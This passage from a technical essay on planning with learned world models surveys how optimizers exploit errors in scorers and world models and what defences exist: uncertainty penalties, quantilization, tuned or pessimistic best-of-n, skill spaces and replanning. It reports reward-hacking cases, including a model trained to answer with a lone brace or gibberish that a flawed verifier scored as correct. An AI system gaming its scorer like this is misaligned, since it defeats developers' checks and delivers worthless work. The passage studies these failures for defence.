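Unlike most planners, best-of-n starts from familiar answers and can move only a limited distance from them. Its candidates come from a model trained on human writing, and in the experiment by Gao and colleagues the proxy was trained on that same model's answers. Selection then moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. CEM starts from random motions, which may already be unlike the recordings that trained the world model, and then moves further away. In the earlier example of a plan made of ten numbers, CEM's narrowing came to about 41 nats, compared with 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers. Gradient-based planning has no such limit.

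Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because much of the change it measures may have nothing to do with the score. These figures therefore don't mean that CEM overoptimizes four times as much. In the small simulated tasks described earlier, a plan is also a short series of motions, which allows fewer strange options than a page of text does. CEM solved every PointMaze problem without an anchor. Some planners do have a partial anchor. TD-MPC2, for example, takes some of its candidate plans from a trained policy.

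A planner can also go wrong because it scores a prediction, and the prediction itself can be wrong. This happened on Wall, where the world model had learned from faulty position labels. Best-of-n experiments can't reveal prediction errors because they score the finished answer, so only the score can be wrong. The exception may be code or advice, whose value depends on what happens when someone uses it.

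A planner can observe the outcome of its actions and replan, whereas a best-of-n system usually gives its answer once and learns nothing from the result. The older curves for language models therefore probably overstate the harm to a planner whose mistakes are visible and minor. When mistakes can't be undone, frequent replanning may be worse, because every new search is another chance to find a bad plan. If each search had an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible damage, the chance of such damage over 100 searches would be about 63%.

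A planner that learns from outcomes resembles a developer who repeatedly collects new ratings and retrains the scorer. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this retraining helps during reinforcement learning, where the gold score followed a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. If the developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrains the scorer between them, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one stage to two would then raise the score as much as going from 10 to 20, so retraining reduces overoptimization but with diminishing returns.

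Reinforcement learning against a scorer, unlike both kinds of run-time search, stores what it finds in the model's weights. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on math problems, using a learned verifier to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They had fine-tuned this verifier, which made it more accurate on fixed examples. After about 450 rounds of training, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while an independent grader's scores fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

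Best-of-n would rarely have found that exploit. If the original model answered with a lone brace once in a million attempts, picking the best of 1,000 answers would return it at most 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such an answer a little more common in every round until the model gives it routinely, but the model has to come across the exploit first. Before it was fine-tuned, the verifier that Huang and colleagues used was not exploited in training, yet in direct tests it accepted meaningless symbols as correct answers 24% of the time. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this weakness. A verifier that gave a verdict without written reasoning resisted exploitation in both the direct tests and the training.

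Reinforcement learning appears to optimize and overoptimize more slowly than best-of-n when both are measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods were much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and that reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early.

How developers can deal with an exploit also depends on where it is. A trained model that answers every problem with a brace will fail its first test, but correcting the verifier won't help until the developers retrain the model or return to an earlier version. A planner has to find an exploit again in each search, so it may pass many tests and then fail on a new goal, but correcting the cost function protects the next plan. LeCun's agent would lose part of that advantage, because its reactive policy could keep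 repeating exploits copied from earlier plans.

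## Trials of penalties for uncertainty

A common defense against a faulty world model is to add a charge to every plan that relies on the model where it is unreliable. The planner then minimizes

$$\hat C(a) + \lambda \sum_{t} U(\hat z_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat C(a)$ is the predicted cost of the action sequence $a$, $U$ estimates how uncertain the world model is about each step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a strange plan has a predicted cost of 2 and a total uncertainty of 5, while a familiar plan has a cost of 4 and an uncertainty of 1. An ordinary planner picks the strange plan. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 7 and 5, and the planner picks the familiar one.

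The spread penalty in LeCun's 2022 design covers only uncertainty about events that the model represents as random. The penalty $U$ is meant to cover uncertainty due to what the model has not learned, which more data would reduce.

### Ways of estimating uncertainty

With an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. For $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar f$, a typical measure of disagreement is

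$$U(z,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\| f_i(z,a) - \bar f(z,a) \right\|^2.$$

Dropout gives a similar measure from a single network. The system runs the network several times, each time with a different random set of its internal units switched off, and computes the variance of the predictions.

Other estimates measure how familiar a predicted situation is, meaning how closely it resembles the training data. A denoising autoencoder $g$ is a network trained to remove random noise from recorded states and actions. It barely changes a familiar input $x$ but moves an unfamiliar one toward the data, so $\|g(x) - x\|^2$ can serve as the penalty. A variational autoencoder compresses and rebuilds its input, and its reconstruction error can also serve as a penalty because it tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Developers can also measure the distance to the nearest training example. Familiarity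 is an indirect sign of accuracy, however, because a model may predict an unusual motion correctly or an ordinary one wrongly.

### Learning to drive from recorded traffic

LeCun's group measured the problem three years before he published his architecture. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019), Henaff, Canziani and LeCun used 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from Interstate 80, which contained 5,596 car trajectories. They converted the recordings into simplified overhead images centered on one car and trained a world model to predict the next image from the car's acceleration and steering. The cost was low when the car kept its distance from other cars and stayed in its lane.

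They then trained a policy through the frozen world model. Starting from a recorded scene, the policy drove for many imagined steps, and they updated its weights to lower the predicted cost plus $\lambda U$, where $U$ was the variance of the model's predictions under dropout. The table compares policies trained with and without the penalty, using a version of the world model that makes a single prediction for each action.

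| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Average distance driven | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Reached the end of the road safely | 0% | 73.5% |

The unpenalized policy had less than half the predicted cost of the penalized one, yet it crashed or left the road within about 15 meters on average. Leaving the steering and speed unchanged did better, succeeding 16.2% of the time. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the unpenalized policy exploited errors in the world model. Their best version, which also modeled chance events, succeeded 74.8% of the time. The other cars followed recorded paths and could not react, which probably made the task harder than real traffic.

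The drop in uncertainty from 1,081.2 to 0.4 is weak evidence by itself, because the penalized policy was optimized to lower it. The success rate is much better evidence, because it was measured by driving in the replayed traffic rather than in the world model.

This experiment trained a policy rather than planning at run time. The policy used the same weights in every traffic scene, so an error in only a few scenes would have had little influence on its training. A run-time planner searches separately in each scene and can exploit an error that exists only there. The study shows that a penalty can prevent exploitation during training, but preventing it may be harder when a planner uses the same penalty.

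### Planning with PETS and denoising autoencoders

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS is a run-time planner that uses an ensemble of networks without an explicit penalty for uncertainty. Each network predicts a range of next states. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains, the planner samples from that range and feeds each sample back into the model to build many imagined futures for one action sequence. It scores the sequence by averaging over these futures. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, PETS matched leading methods that use no world model, with 8 to 125 times less experience.

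Averaging the networks' predictions reduces the effect of an error that only one network makes. But if half the networks predict a cost of 0 for a plan and half predict 10, the plan scores 5, the same as if they had all predicted 5. A penalty on disagreement would raise only the first plan's score.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They expect a more efficient optimizer to be more likely to exploit the model's errors. They first tested this on a simulated chemical reactor. A network learned the reactor's behavior from about half a million recorded steps, and a gradient planner chose valve settings for the next 30 hours, intended to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour.

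Without a penalty, the plan changed the valves abruptly, the reactor's behavior diverged from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. The cost function already included a target pressure below that limit, so a pressure term alone did not keep the reactor safe. With the denoising penalty, the prediction stayed close to the reactor's actual behavior, and production reached the target in about ten hours, much sooner than with a controller engineers designed by hand. This test is relevant to LeCun's proposal because AMI Labs lists industrial process control among its intended uses.

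On half-cheetah, adding the penalty to planners that used trained PETS models raised CEM's average score from 10,955 to 12,967. Adam, a gradient method, failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. Scores varied by about 3,000 points between runs, so luck may explain part of CEM's gain, but it does not explain why Adam worked only with the penalty. The penalty made no noticeable difference on cartpole, a pole-balancing task with a single control, because neither planner exploited the model's errors there.

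Boney and colleagues also found that frequent replanning gives the planner more opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Each new search starts from the previous solution, so the planner in effect optimizes the same plan for longer. This extra optimization counteracts the benefit of fresh observations.

### What an accurate penalty would guarantee

Let $C(a)$ be the true cost of a plan and $U(a)$ its total uncertainty. Suppose that the penalty is at least as large as the error for every plan, so that $|\hat C(a) - C(a)| \le \lambda U(a)$. If $\hat a$ is the plan with the lowest penalized cost and $a$ is any other plan, then

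$$C(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat C(\hat a) + \lambda U(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat C(a) + \lambda U(a) \;\le\; C(a) + 2\lambda U(a).$$

The true cost of the chosen plan is therefore never higher than its penalized cost. The chosen plan is at most $2\lambda U(a)$ worse than any alternative $a$. If a robot has a familiar way to push the block, for which $U$ is small, the plan it chooses cannot be much worse.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for a policy trained inside a world model, where the penalty lowers the reward instead of raising the cost. Under their mildest assumption, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99. An estimated error of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next state would then lower the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest reward available in one step, so the policy would avoid almost anything unfamiliar.

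In practice, MOPO lets the user choose $\lambda$ and sets $U$ to the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, but MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, the unpenalized method it builds on, on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping. On the twelfth, which mixed expert and mediocre hopping, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and imitating the data scored 111.9.

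The penalty also allowed new behavior. Trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah running, MOPO learned to make it jump as it ran. MOPO scored 4,017 on the new task, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded run. A soft penalty allows a few uncertain steps if they lead to a large enough gain.

*MOReL* (2020), by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses a stricter rule. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. If a plan enters an unknown pair, the imagined rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, from which it can never leave, and the plan receives a large negative reward, $-\kappa$. In the practical version that *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, a pair counts as unknown when the largest disagreement between any two networks exceeds a threshold:

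$$\max_{i,j}\; \mathbb{E}\left\| s'_i - s'_j \right\| > \text{threshold}.$$

Here $s'_i$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts. With a large enough $\kappa$, no gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for entering an unknown pair. MOReL's rule thus resembles a hard constraint, while a large enough gain on the task can outweigh MOPO's penalty.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

These guarantees require an estimate that is high enough for every plan. But the estimate also comes from learned networks, so it has errors too. A planner that minimizes predicted cost plus penalty will favor plans for which the model underestimates both the cost and the uncertainty.

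An imperfect estimate of uncertainty can greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example of one exploitable plan in 10,000, a search through 9,000 random candidates had a 59% chance of finding one. If the penalty rules out 99% of the exploitable plans, the chance falls to 0.9%. CEM and gradient planners don't search at random, though, so they can reach the remaining errors far more often.

Boney and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method, that the planner will exploit the weaknesses of the network that is supposed to restrain it. They reply that a denoising autoencoder resists this because it learns the gradient of the data's log-probability. In theory, the best denoiser for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies

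$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. A gradient planner can use this correction to move back toward familiar plans.

The reply is incomplete, because the size of the correction depends on the slope of the density, not its height. Suppose a robot's recordings show it passing an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If a plan goes straight down the middle, the pulls toward the two sides cancel, so an ideal denoiser doesn't change it and the penalty is zero, even though the robot would drive into the obstacle.

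Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, replaced the denoising error with a learned energy, which is high where data are rare and would therefore penalize the middle route. With CEM and the trained PETS models, this version scored 13,052 on half-cheetah, about the same as the denoising version. The energy fixes the flat-slope problem, but it is also a learned function and may be low in places where it should be high.

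Ensembles have a different weakness in latent world models. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent world model behind Dreamer, a system that trains policies on predicted futures. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. On four simulated movement tasks, they predicted 50 steps with the world model, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted and simulated body positions.

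When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar rollouts, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The error also grew when the starting state was familiar, although disagreement stayed low. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the imagined future drifts back toward situations common in the training data, whatever the real body is doing. The world model also overestimated rewards, probably because its training data contained many successful movements. An ensemble that worked with exact physical states instead of latent ones had high uncertainty when its predictions went wrong, as the penalty requires.

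This affects how a planner should combine uncertainty across steps. Suppose that disagreement is 1.0 during the first two steps of a 50-step plan and 0.1 during the rest. The average is 0.136, barely above the 0.1 of an entirely familiar plan, even though the prediction may have gone wrong at the start. MOReL's rule would handle this case better, because it halts the rollout at the first step above the threshold, so a later return to familiar states cannot offset the early disagreement.

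Berger and colleagues used actions from a trained policy, so they did not measure what a planner would find if it searched for low disagreement. Their evidence for the attractor comes mainly from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, and they describe what they saw as observations rather than definitive findings. They suspect that the cause lies in the way this kind of world model learns its latent states, so a JEPA might behave differently. The planners tested on LeWM also plan only five latent steps ahead, which leaves less time for drift.

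Tian and colleagues ran a planner with an ensemble penalty on the Wall task, and success rose from 39% to only 61%. Detecting adversarial plans by their novelty scores worked barely better than chance. Both results fit the view that such penalties reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it.

### Recent penalties for latent planners

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a penalty for unfamiliar states to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the world model. During each CEM search, the planner passed every predicted latent state through the autoencoder and added the weighted reconstruction error to the distance from the goal.

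The training sets were kept small to test how the penalty would work with a poor world model. A simulated robot arm pushed loose grains, pushed a rope and rearranged a cloth. With the best penalty weight for each task, the penalty reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth, averaged over five scenes per task.

This success is compatible with the poor results of novelty scores on Wall. Jing and Boularias used the score during the search, so it could influence which candidates survived each round. Tian and colleagues tested whether such a score could be used to identify failures after a search without the penalty had finished. The tasks also differed. A model trained on very little data probably makes many errors in situations that look unfamiliar, and a familiarity score can help detect those.

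Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, propose LEAP, a planner that uses a second check on the outcome instead of an estimate of uncertainty. In their example of the problem, a CEM search on PushT reached a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

LEAP decodes the predicted final states into physical quantities and compares these with the known values for the goal, so a plan must score well both in latent space and on the decoded values. LEAP also starts from actions predicted by a network trained on expert actions, improves them by gradient steps and then clips them to an allowed range. Across PushT, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, it succeeded in 94.8% of trials, against 77.5% for CEM with the same LeWM world models.

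Most of that improvement came from parts of LEAP other than the second check. In a smaller comparison with 50 trials per task, CEM succeeded 77.0% of the time, LEAP without the check 91.0%, and full LEAP 96.5%. The decoder reads the latent states that the world model predicts, so if the model wrongly predicts that a push will move the block, the decoder will probably report that the block has moved. The check can catch a plan whose predicted ending resembles the goal only in latent space, but it is unlikely to catch false predictions of what the actions will do. It also needs numerical measurements of the goal, which a robot with only a goal photograph would lack.

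### The price of a large penalty

A penalty large enough to exclude every dangerous error will also exclude some good plans. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted cost of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while a new plan has a predicted cost of 1 and an uncertainty of 1. If both predictions are correct, the new plan is much better, but the planner chooses the familiar one once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.4. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the predicted costs stop affecting the choice and the planner picks the plan with the lowest uncertainty.

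Jing and Boularias varied the weight on their autoencoder penalty. The table shows how much the final distance from the goal changed compared with planning without the penalty. A minus sign means the result was closer.

| Weight | Grains | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

At a weight of 0.5, the planner had lost about 90% of its best gain on grains and three quarters on rope. Jing and Boularias suspect that the penalty had begun to outweigh the goal. With only five scenes per task, some of the variation is probably noise, and choosing the best weight separately for each task exaggerates the benefit for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. But a single weight of 0.25 improved results on all three tasks.

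Increasing a penalty's weight can lower success before raising it. When Pham and Bera varied the weight on LEAP's second check, success on Reacher was 86% without the check, fell to 68% at weights of 1 and 3, and rose to 92% at 10. They suggest that the two terms pulled the search toward different solutions when their strengths were similar. A developer who tried only weights of 1 and 3 would have concluded that the check was harmful.

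The penalty can also slow later learning. In the first study by Boney and colleagues, agents with the denoising penalty learned to run within a few attempts, but stopped improving after about ten, and PETS eventually overtook them. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration. An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty about them. The curiosity that LeCun wants would require rewarding uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Boney and colleagues recommend adding exploration as a separate, explicit objective, so that developers can balance it against the harm expected from it in dangerous settings.

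## Trials of cautious search

An uncertainty penalty changes a plan's score, but the planner still picks the plan that scores best. Other remedies limit how strongly the planner optimizes, restrict which plans it can consider, or correct the world model while the robot is working.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilization in a 2016 workshop paper. The designer supplies a fraction $q$ and a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the actions a person would plausibly take. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, it could draw 10,000 actions from $\gamma$ and return one of the best 100.

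This rule makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$. If $P(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action $a$, and $c(a) \ge 0$ is any measure of harm, then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If plans drawn from $\gamma$ cause a serious accident one time in a million, the quantilizer's plans cause one at most one time in 10,000. The designer doesn't need an accurate score or a list of possible harms. *Embedded Agency* points out that nobody has to trust any individual action either. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely safe.

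MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other method with the same limit on harm does better than the quantilizer. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but its choices average the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer's. Drawing a million candidates instead of 10,000 leaves the quantilizer's limit at 100, whereas taking the best of a million raises the limit to a million.

Lowering $q$ increases the risk. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 under $\gamma$ is an exploit and that exploits outscore all other plans. Exploits make up 1% of the quantilizer's choices at $q = 0.01$, 10% at 0.001 and 100% at 0.0001. A developer who lowered $q$ step by step might see better results for a while and then complete failure, which is the danger that *Embedded Agency* describes.

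The limit applies to benefits too. If $\gamma$ contains an excellent plan with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. Staying close to ordinary behavior means rarely choosing such plans, and this drawback is greatest on the new problems for which people most want a planner.

The harder objection is that someone has to supply the trusted distribution. A language model's ordinary answers are one candidate, but there is no reason to think CEM's random motions are safe. A network could learn $\gamma$ from recordings of people, but it would have little data on the rare actions that cause the most harm. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Surgery, for example, carries large risks that its benefits justify. A quantilizer with an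 inaccurate score could multiply those risks without keeping the benefits.

Taylor found a further problem with repeated choices, which a robot makes when it replans after every action. Five separate choices at $q = 0.01$ can make a particular sequence of actions $100^5$, or ten billion, times as likely. Harms that add up stay within the original limit, but harms that depend on the whole sequence can exceed it, as when five small pushes together move a glass off a table.

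*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that doesn't need human behavior as a starting point. The agent visits every state, records the observed reward, and then settles in a random state whose reward exceeds a threshold. This works if truly good states far outnumber the states where the reward signal is corrupt, but visiting every state is unsafe if any of them is fatal. GreaterWrong's forum wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

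### Tuning the strength of selection

A developer can measure where selection starts to do damage instead of limiting harm in advance. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem doesn't imply that every proxy eventually causes a decline, although they call it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking."

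The theorem helps identify when the true reward must decline. As n grows without limit, best-of-n returns only the answers with the highest proxy scores. If those answers are worse than the ones a moderate n returns, the true reward must fall at some point, and because it has only one turning point, it can't recover later.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile under the proxy, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. A random answer is worth 0.49 on average. The answer with the highest proxy score is worth 0.81 on average in a batch of 10, but only 0.36 in a batch of 100, because most batches of 100 contain an answer from the worthless top 1%.

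Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with an algorithm they call HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and estimates $r(u)$, the true reward at each percentile. It then solves for the n at which the average true reward stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

They also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, the same exponential weighting that MPPI uses. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random choice, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best $\lambda$, proxy scores and true scores are no longer positively correlated among the answers the method returns.

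In one test, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved a 10% higher true reward than best-of-n. The researchers also trained small reward models on a larger model's judgments, as Gao and colleagues had done. Tuning recovered the peak true reward whenever overoptimization occurred, and when a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting ignored it.

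Tuning gives up little capability, because its target is the peak of the curve, but it requires true scores. Developers of a chatbot can buy a sample of careful ratings. To get true scores for a robot with a new goal, someone would have to execute plans, including the dangerous ones at the far end of the curve. The tuned value is also an average over prompts, but the turning point can vary widely between problems, as the formula by Yano and colleagues implies.

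### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the weakness of best-of-n to its single setting. A larger n makes it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, but it also makes the selection greedier. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

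Here $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers, and $C$ is small when the model already produces the comparison policy's answers fairly often. The first term falls as $n$ grows, but the second rises. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 for 100 answers. For 10,000 answers it is 1, the entire range of scores. The researchers construct cases where the actual loss grows this way.

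Their alternative separates the two roles. It returns answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's ordinary probability of the answer, $\hat r(y)$ is its score, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers scoring below the cutoff never appear. Above it, the weight grows in a straight line rather than exponentially. No answer becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before, so the method resembles a quantilizer that still favors the higher scores within its permitted group.

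The system uses one batch of answers to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Later candidates go unused, so they can't make the selection greedier, and the guaranteed performance doesn't fall as n grows. On the GSM8K math problems, accuracy eventually declined with best-of-n but not with the pessimistic method.

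The guarantee only sets a minimum for performance, which can still fall if it starts above that minimum. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, reports that the method seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It attributes this to the method treating all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones.

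*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the score of each text answer. The penalty is the error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. This error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers.

The researchers generated n answers per problem, up to 512, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with a reward model called OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

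| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, peak | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, n = 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, peak | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500, n = 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, peak | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BigBench-Hard, n = 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak, so caution didn't reduce capability there. The researchers describe the improvement with n as monotonic, but accuracy with the combined score fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores did more harm than good at large n.

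Some of the gain may come from the penalty favoring answers in the expected format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. This would help less on tasks with no standard format.

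Making the penalty network more accurate didn't make it a better safeguard. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, against 81% to 82% with smaller ones. The larger networks probably also reproduced the features of unusual answers, which the penalty was meant to catch. The experiments stopped at 512 answers, so they don't show how the penalty performs when the search is strong enough to find the penalty's own errors.

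### Searching over realistic actions

When a planner draws random motor commands, the world model has to predict the results of movements unlike any in its training data. Random commands make a four-legged robot with eight joints twitch, while the training recordings show coordinated steps. *Skill-JEPA* narrows the search to motions that resemble the recordings, without changing the planner.

A variational autoencoder compresses each recorded sequence of four actions into a short vector called a skill. A decoder turns the skill back into actions using the robot's current latent state, so the same skill can produce different movements in different poses. Training pushes the skills toward a standard normal distribution, from which CEM draws its first candidates. The world model learns to predict the effects of skills, and the planner searches over skills instead of raw actions.

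The paper proves a bound on the model's average error for the planner's first candidates:

$$\text{error on candidates} \;\le\; \text{error on training skills} + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{training skills} \,\|\, \text{candidates})},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error and both distributions are for the same starting state. If the planner draws the skills that the training data contained, the last term vanishes.

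Planning with skills instead of raw actions raised the average success rate from 42% to 62% for goals 80 steps away, across three world models and four standard tasks. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, success at a distance of two cells rose from 0.4% to 38%. Skills made no difference on Reacher, where raw actions already worked well. Restricting the search improved performance on these tasks because most of the excluded motions were useless.

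Control experiments support the explanation. Without the training term that matches skills to the planner's distribution, skills did no better than raw actions on one task and clearly worse on three. Adjusting CEM afterward to match the skills' overall mean and variance didn't fix this, because the skills available in each state still filled only part of that distribution. On most tasks, the full method was more accurate on the planner's first candidates, though it wasn't generally more accurate on recorded data.

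The protection weakens as the search continues. On Two-Rooms with goals 80 steps away, drawing one batch of skills and choosing the best one succeeded 94% of the time, while CEM's repeated refinement over the same skills succeeded 69%. The bound doesn't cover refinement, which can move the search toward skills that are rare in the training data. The researchers suggest keeping later rounds close to the original distribution.

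Diffusion planners use a model of past behavior throughout the search. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing a little noise at a time, as many image generators do. In Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, each sample is a whole trajectory of states and actions. The planner starts from noise and, at every denoising step, also moves the trajectory slightly toward lower cost. The result is roughly a draw from

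$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{-w\,C(\tau)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the learned probability of trajectory $\tau$, $C(\tau)$ is its predicted cost, and $w$ sets the strength of the pull toward low cost.

A large enough error in the cost can overcome this preference for familiar behavior. Suppose a bad trajectory is a million times rarer in the data than a good one, but its predicted cost is mistakenly 20 lower. With $w = 0.5$, the planner is still about 45 times as likely to choose the good trajectory, but with $w = 1$ it is about 485 times as likely to choose the bad one. A quantilizer avoids this problem because its limit of $1/q$ holds however wrong the score is.

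*Skill-JEPA* also cites LeWAM, which combines these approaches by searching over the random noise that a generative policy turns into actions. All such methods make plans more realistic, but a realistic plan can still be unsafe, as when a smooth, ordinary reach hits someone's hand. On the Cube task, CEM's adversarial plans consisted mostly of actions within the normal range.

### What replanning can repair

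These limits apply before the robot moves, while replanning helps only after it has moved, by reducing how much of a faulty plan it carries out. Suppose a robot arm plans 25 movements of one centimeter each but carries out only five before taking a new picture. A wrong prediction about the last 20 may then do no harm, because the robot can still change them.

How much this helps depends on how many failures leave the task recoverable. Let $s$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds and $r$ the chance that a failed attempt can be repaired. If the attempts are independent and the robot can keep trying, its overall chance of success is

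$$\frac{s}{1 - (1-s)\,r}.$$

With $s = 0.6$, success rises to 94% if 90% of failures are repairable, but only to 75% if half are. If no failures are repairable, it stays at 60%. This fits the earlier results, in which replanning helped more on Wall than on Cube.

It is optimistic to assume that attempts fail independently, because a frozen world model and cost function will probably make the same error when the robot returns to the same situation. The robot also has to detect the failure, which it can't do if the encoder gives success and failure nearly the same latent state.

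Committing to only a few actions at a time also offers little protection when a single action can cause the damage, such as opening the wrong valve or letting go of a glass. An engineer could require extra checks before irreversible actions, but the system would need to recognize them in advance, often using the same world model that might be wrong. Replanning can also make a system less capable, because each search takes time and a robot that keeps switching between two equally good routes around an obstacle may make no progress.

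### Updating the model after each action

Replanning with a frozen model updates the robot's estimate of the scene but not the model that predicts how the scene will respond. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) also corrects the model, using differences between prediction and outcome, as LeCun, a co-author, had suggested.

After executing a block of five actions, the system compares the model's predicted latent state with the encoding of the new image. It takes one gradient step to reduce the error on the five most recent transitions, changing only the final layers of the encoder and the predictor. Then it plans again with the updated model. On PushT, this added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

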